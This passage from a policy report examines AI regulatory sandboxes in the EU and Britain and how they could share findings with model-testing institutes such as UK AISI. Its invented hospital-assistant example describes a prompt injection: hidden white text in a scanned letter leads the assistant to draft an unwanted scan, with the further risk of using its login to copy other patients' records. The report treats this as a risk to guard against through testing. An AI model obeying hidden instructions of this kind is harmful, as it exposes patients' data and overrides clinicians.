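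Limits on how information is used could help with that. Under the July amendment, when the AI Office collects information through its supervisory powers over products, it may use that information only for the purposes of the AI Act. This limit would not reassure a frontier developer much, because those purposes include fining the developer over its model. The limit also may not cover what a participant shares voluntarily in a sandbox, since that information would come through Article 57 instead of the office's supervisory powers.

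The preamble to the same amendment contains a stricter rule that the AI Office could copy. For companies subject to both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the authorities are to use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If the AI Office adopted the same rule for its sandbox and its enforcement of the model rules, a developer could show the office an early model without giving it evidence for a fine.

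Such a rule would need exceptions. If a trial showed that a model could carry out a serious attack on a hospital network, the office could not wait for the developer's consent before acting. It could order the developer to fix the problem, since Article 57 leaves its corrective powers intact, but still agree not to use the trial documents to justify a fine. The protection should also cover only the documents, not the underlying facts. Otherwise a developer could disclose every breach it knew of on the first day of a trial and claim immunity for all of them. The Commission could still discover the same facts through its own investigation, although it would be difficult to prove that the investigation used nothing from the sandbox when the staff involved work in the same office and talk informally.

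Independent evaluation could provide another safeguard. Under the November preamble, the AI Board and the Commission should evaluate the sandboxes, including any at EU level, and may have an independent body do the work. If the Commission evaluated its own sandbox, it would be judging a programme it had designed, staffed and run. An independent evaluator could compare how the office treated participants and other companies, and check whether it had ever acted against a product it had helped.

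The Commission's precedent for its expanded role is its enforcement of the Digital Services Act, which it said had shown the value of clear procedures and close cooperation with national authorities. That experience is relevant to investigating large technology companies from Brussels, but it has little bearing on combining investigation with advice, because the Digital Services Act has no sandboxes.

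The FCA is a closer parallel. It ran the first fintech sandbox while keeping its power to punish firms, and many still applied. But many of those firms needed a licence from the FCA before they could sell anything, so they had to show the regulator how their products worked eventually. A frontier developer needs no licence to release a model in the EU, so it would have less reason to show the AI Office a weakness it could first fix in private.

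## Linking separate sandboxes and testing institutes

When one body runs the sandbox and another tests models before deployment, a developer can show the testing institute a weakness without showing it to officials who could fine the company. But the officials who supervise a product may then know little about the model inside it. The two bodies could narrow that gap in four main ways.

| Link | What passes between the bodies | What allows it | Where it fails |
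|---|---|---|---|
| Model test as a condition of entry | A record that an institute has tested the model | Terms in a sandbox plan or licence | The start-up cannot make the developer submit its model |
| Lent staff and tools | Test software, or an engineer for a few weeks | Open-source licences and secondment agreements | The engineer may know secrets that the trial cannot use |
| Incidents sent back | Descriptions and logs of failures | Some reporting duties in the EU, agreement elsewhere | The most useful logs often contain personal data |
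| Shared outside assessors | Test results or audit findings | Contracts | Whoever pays the assessor may influence it |

### UK AISI and the AI Growth Lab

Britain is the obvious place to look for such links because one ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), houses UK AISI and also proposed the AI Growth Lab, a sandbox for the whole economy that is so far only advisory. Yet AISI and the Lab have had little to do with each other. DSIT's call for evidence, *AI Growth Lab* (2025), suggested that a lead regulator could run each sandbox, or that central government could run a single Lab and use "AISI intelligence about advanced AI development" to anticipate new products. That intelligence would help officials decide which sandbox to open next, but it would not necessarily include test results for the model inside a particular product.

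In *The UK government has announced plans to introduce regulatory sandboxes*, written for the law firm Bird & Bird a day after the announcement, Deniston and Bickerstaff (2025) read the Lab as a "shift away from" UK AISI, because the Lab would promote growth while the institute works on safety and security. This reading fits the government's language better than its spending. The government promised UK AISI more money in October 2026 and lobbied Washington to restore the institute's early access to American models. These later decisions do not suggest that it was abandoning the institute.

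Ministers have kept the Lab and UK AISI separate. In the House of Lords in March 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the government to consider legislation on superintelligent AI as it developed the Lab. Baroness Lloyd replied that the Lab was "separate from considerations on the development of superintelligent AI", according to Parallel Parliament. She pointed instead to UK AISI, which tests such models and can advise the government and businesses on their risks.

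The advisory Lab opened without UK AISI. *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services*, the government's June 2026 announcement, names four participating bodies: the Solicitors Regulation Authority, the Council for Licensed Conveyancers, the Legal Services Board and the Information Commissioner's Office. Leaving the institute out is reasonable for a first sandbox on legal services, because a tool that drafts contracts mostly raises questions about professional duties and client confidentiality, which UK AISI does not study. The institute's absence would matter more in a sandbox for hospitals.

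### An invented example: a hospital assistant

Suppose a British start-up builds an assistant for hospital doctors on a frontier model that it accesses through an API. The model came out last month, and UK AISI tested it before its release. The assistant listens to a consultation, writes the notes, reads the patient's record and drafts orders for blood tests and scans, which a doctor then approves. The start-up takes the assistant to the AI Airlock, the sandbox run by the MHRA, Britain's regulator of medicines and medical devices.

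The start-up and its assistant are invented, but the AI Airlock is real and, according to DSIT, is already working on tools that transcribe and summarise consultations. A tool that only takes notes faces lighter requirements than one that influences clinical decisions, and the invented assistant takes notes and also influences decisions.

| Question | Who would test it |
|---|---|
| Could the model break into a company's network? | UK AISI |
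| Could it help an amateur make a pathogen? | UK AISI |
| How hard is it to get round the model's safeguards? | UK AISI |
| Do the notes leave out an allergy that the patient mentioned? | The sandbox |
| Does the assistant understand patients with strong accents? | The sandbox |
| Do doctors notice a wrong order, or do they approve everything? | The sandbox |
| Could hidden text in a scanned letter make the assistant use its hospital login to copy other patients' records? | Probably neither |
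| If the developer updates the model overnight, will every hospital see the same new error in the morning? | Probably neither |

Both bodies would probably miss the danger from the scanned letter, because it depends on both the model's skill at moving through a network and the access that the hospital's login gives it. UK AISI would know how skilled the model is, but its simulated network would not include this hospital's login. The MHRA would know what the login can reach, but would mostly watch doctors using the assistant as the start-up intended.

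A sandbox with good outside testers would come closer. The testers in Singapore's scheme try hostile prompts and look for data leaks. The OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust* describes a chatbot in the Singapore pilot that handled English questions safely but leaked confidential information when asked in Mandarin. A hospital would want to know if its assistant had a flaw like this, and a test of the model alone could easily miss it, since the confidential information was in the product.

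### Testing the model before admitting the product

The MHRA could admit the assistant to its sandbox on the condition that a testing institute had examined the model inside it. The MHRA would then need a record of the test that included the model's version and the main findings. Some of this information is already public, because developers report UK AISI's results in some of their system cards.

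The selection criteria in the EU's draft sandbox rules did not include such a test, and the final regulation leaves authorities little room to add their own. An EU authority could therefore more easily write the requirement into the sandbox plan. In Britain, DSIT has proposed that each company in the full version of the Lab hold a licence specifying its safeguards, monitoring and restrictions. The licence could also require the company to use a tested model.

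The condition cannot be met when nobody has tested the model. Neither the start-up nor UK AISI can order the developer to submit it. If a developer declined, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5.1, the MHRA would have to turn the start-up away because of another company's decision. UK AISI concentrates on leading models, so many products would lack a test, especially those built on smaller or modified models. An institute can test open-weight models without permission, but it would still have to find the time.

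The MHRA also could not ask UK AISI to pass a model, because UK AISI does not declare models safe. The MHRA would have to work out for itself what a test result means for a hospital. For example, if the model had taken over a simulated company network, the MHRA might admit the assistant to the sandbox but block its internet access and limit its login to the records of the patient in the room.

A compulsory model test may be excessive for a tool that only drafts notes for a doctor to check. The case for a test is stronger when a trial removes the human check. DSIT gives the example of X-rays and CT scans, where British radiation rules make a registered professional responsible for interpreting the results. The Lab could test AI that interprets them alone, in which case a fault in the model could affect the patient directly.

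Compulsory access would make the condition fairer to start-ups, because developers could no longer refuse a test. In November 2026 *Guardrails for growth*, a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of legal powers to access models among the gaps in British regulation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before release. None of the three is law, but if one passed, a sandbox authority could check whether the regulator had evaluated a model instead of relying on the developer's goodwill.

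### Lending staff and tools

UK AISI could lend the MHRA an engineer for a few weeks, which public bodies can usually arrange by agreement, or the MHRA could run the institute's free, open-source software itself. The OECD reports that regulators often lack the technical expertise to supervise complex AI systems, and it does not settle how they could build enough of it for sandboxes that involve frontier-level AI. DSIT wants the Lab to bring "deep AI expertise" to regulators with skills gaps, and UK AISI is one of the few places in government that has it.

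Lending engineers would take little of the British institute's staff time at the present scale. Legal Futures' *Legal Services AI Growth Lab opens doors for applications* reported that around a dozen ideas would go through the advisory Lab's first round. If each needed two weeks of an engineer's time, twelve would take 24 weeks, about half a working year, from an institute with more than 100 technical staff. The EU would find it harder. If all 27 member states ran twelve trials a year, the same help would take 648 weeks, or about 14 engineers working full-time, which is more than the AI Office could easily spare.

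A lent engineer may also have confidential knowledge of the model. Suppose the engineer had tested the frontier model for UK AISI and knew of a jailbreak that the developer had not yet fixed. Using the jailbreak on the hospital assistant could reveal it to the start-up, but leaving it out would knowingly weaken the test. UK AISI could send someone who had never worked on that model, but that person would be less useful.

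According to the OECD, an Israeli government fund gives regulators financial support, legal advice and mentoring when they launch AI sandboxes, and gives grants to participating firms. A regulator with its own budget can hire testers who don't know any other developer's secrets, if it can find them.

### Sending incidents back to the institute

Suppose a patient brings in a letter during the Airlock trial that contains instructions in white text, invisible to a person reading the page. The assistant follows them and drafts an order for an unwanted scan, which the doctor notices. The MHRA could send UK AISI the text of the letter, the model version and a list of the assistant's permissions. UK AISI could then write a hundred similar letters about invented patients and use them to test several models. If other models also followed the hidden instructions, the fault would affect many other products.

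This link requires little from the developer, because UK AISI could reproduce the fault on a released model with an ordinary customer account. UK AISI could follow up the Mandarin leak in Singapore in the same way, by checking whether other models are more likely to leak information in some languages than in others.

The EU already has part of the legal route, because sandbox authorities send suspension notices and annual reports to the AI Office. But an annual report can arrive a year after an incident, when the developer may have replaced the model. In Britain, the Commons committee listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting as a gap, so the MHRA and UK AISI would need their own agreement.

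Responsible AI UK (2026), a research network that answered DSIT's call for evidence, asked for a shared record of the harms and risks that come up in the Lab's trials. It also suggested logging AI incidents so that people can trace them fully. With such a record, an institute could notice that three unrelated products had failed in the same way, which no single sandbox authority could see.

Patient privacy limits what a hospital can send. Its logs contain patients' own words, so someone has to remove identifying details first and may unknowingly remove the phrase that triggered the fault. Some reports to UK AISI will also be false alarms, because a start-up can easily blame the model for a mistake in the start-up's own instructions.

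### Outside assessors for both

A sandbox authority and a testing institute could also hire the same outside experts. Two American plans show who those experts might be, although both concern frontier models and their developers rather than sandboxes.

The first is a proposal to strengthen Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary US testing scheme. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold for covered frontier models and judges which models meet it. If the threshold is badly designed, no outside technical expert can catch the error.

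It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres to assess the evaluations. These are research organisations that the government pays for long-term technical work, while a university or nonprofit runs them. The proposal names four candidates:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center;
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing;
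- the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory;
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

The Federation of American Scientists argues that these centres have no stake in the outcome because their agreements with the government restrict outside work and they do not depend on developers for money. Officials with security clearance would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services. An extra assessor would add time and cost, but the centres already have Defense Department contracts, secure buildings and suitable staff.

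The centres would be more independent of developers than of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors and already pays them for other work. The proposal counts their existing relationships with the agencies involved as an advantage, and these would help the work go faster. But a centre that hopes to keep its contracts may hesitate to tell the NSA that its threshold is wrong. A second assessor with a different sponsor would reduce that risk.

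The limits on outside work would also make it hard for the centres to work with a sandbox. A start-up could not simply hire one to examine its hospital assistant. A federal health agency might be able to commission the work, but a state sandbox such as Utah's or Texas's would probably find it harder. The Federation's other main recommendation would be easier to adapt. Under it, NIST would publish criteria, based on what each organisation does, for the "trusted partners" that get early access to models. A hospital or sandbox authority could then see whether it qualified.

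The second plan is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have joined. According to Mascellino, the accord calls for an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether a company's internal controls work. These controls should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways. The auditors would send their reports to a committee of independent board members.

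The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December 2026 the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December "to monitor model safety", according to a White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They are also to form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by that date, with minimum internal standards for those controls due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

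The auditors could therefore start work a month before minimum standards exist. The companies will also choose the auditors and presumably pay them, which is the dependence that the Federation of American Scientists wants to avoid. Financial auditors work under a similar arrangement, but the law regulates them and requires public companies to publish the auditors' opinions. President Trump described the accord's commitments only as morally binding.

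An accord auditor could still be useful to a sandbox. If the developer of the hospital assistant's model had signed the accord, its auditor could confirm that the company watches for unauthorised access and warns customers before it changes a model. The MHRA has no right to see the audit, so the developer would have to let the auditor share those findings. This would be a favour to a customer's regulator, but a small enough one that a large hospital system could ask for it in its contract.

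Responsible AI UK notes that the European Commission also gave an outside firm a role, choosing Bird & Bird to manage its blockchain sandbox. The firm appoints specialists to recommend projects for the Commission to approve, then finds the right regulators for each one. Some researchers in the Responsible AI UK network would like an independent body to run the AI Growth Lab, partly to protect it from political manipulation.

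Sharing one assessor saves time because the assessor has to learn the model only once, but a mistake about the model can then affect both assessments. If the assessor wrongly concludes that the model ignores hidden instructions, it probably won't test whether the hospital assistant follows them. The MHRA could guard against this by asking a different team to attack the finished product.

### What can pass in confidence

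A testing institute often cannot share its most useful findings. UK AISI already shares results within government, so it might be able to warn the MHRA about an unfixed weakness in the model. But the MHRA might be unable to tell the start-up, which has to protect the assistant, without revealing what the developer disclosed in confidence. The MHRA could order the start-up to restrict the assistant's login without explaining why, but the start-up would struggle to design a good fix without knowing what the problem was.

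In the US, a sandbox authority would find it even harder to get test results. CAISI has largely stopped publishing its findings. The NSA's benchmark is classified, so Utah's AI office, for example, could not base a decision about a medical product on its scores.

A short test record would avoid many of these problems. In it, the institute could state which version it tested and when, which risks it examined, whether the safeguards were on, and how many tokens the model could use. It could also list precautions for anyone building on the model, such as "do not let it open links in documents", without describing the attacks they guard against. The developer could check the record for trade secrets before the institute released it, but should not be able to remove a precaution just because it looks bad.

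### Tests that go out of date

Testing institutes work in weeks, or even days, while sandboxes take months. The advisory Lab took applications from 3 August to 27 September 2026 and planned to announce its choices on 30 October, according to its page on the government's grants website, *AI Growth Lab*. A company that applied on the first day would have waited 13 weeks for the work to begin, and the work can last nine months, until the scheme closes on 30 July 2027. Anthropic alone announced at least five new models between April and September 2026.

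By the end of a trial, then, the start-up may be using a model that UK AISI never tested. Even a newer version of the same model can behave differently, as UK AISI found with Claude Mythos Preview. Some findings also stay valid longer than others. If a test shows that a model can plan a cyberattack, its successor probably can too, but a finding that it cannot, or that a jailbreak fails, may no longer hold after the next update.

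The start-up could stay on one version for the whole trial if the developer keeps that version available. This would keep the evidence valid, but the assistant would miss improvements, including security fixes. After the trial, the start-up would eventually have to update, and the hospital would then be using a combination that nobody had tested. The Airlock is exploring the related question of how developers can keep improving their models at a pace that is safe for patients, without excessive bureaucracy.

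One solution is for the sandbox plan to say which tests the start-up must repeat after each update. Suppose it keeps 300 invented consultations for this purpose. If an update made the assistant commit a serious error in one consultation in a hundred, the chance of seeing the error at least once would be

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

The start-up could run these overnight, so the check would fit any release schedule. It would usually miss much rarer errors. If the serious error occurred once in 10,000 consultations, the test would catch it only about 3% of the time. A major new model would also need another test by the institute, and the MHRA could keep the assistant on the old version until that test was complete.

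### When a test looks like approval

UK AISI does not certify models, and the government says taking part in the advisory Lab is not approval, endorsement or authorisation. The Lab also offers no safe harbour or letters of comfort, so participants get no promise that regulators will not take action against them. A hospital manager who reads "government-tested model" and "government sandbox" in a brochure could still reasonably think that the government had approved the assistant.

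Responsible AI UK warns of "risk washing", in which companies use their place in a sandbox to market a product and make it seem less risky than it is. Requiring a model test for entry would increase this danger, because admission would look like proof that the model had passed. A start-up might also mislead buyers with a true statement, such as "UK AISI tested the model in our assistant", even if the institute had found a serious weakness.

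The MHRA could address this in the trial terms by letting the start-up mention the model test only if it also gave the version and date and said that UK AISI had not examined the assistant. The hospital would then know to ask who had tested the assistant with a login like its own.
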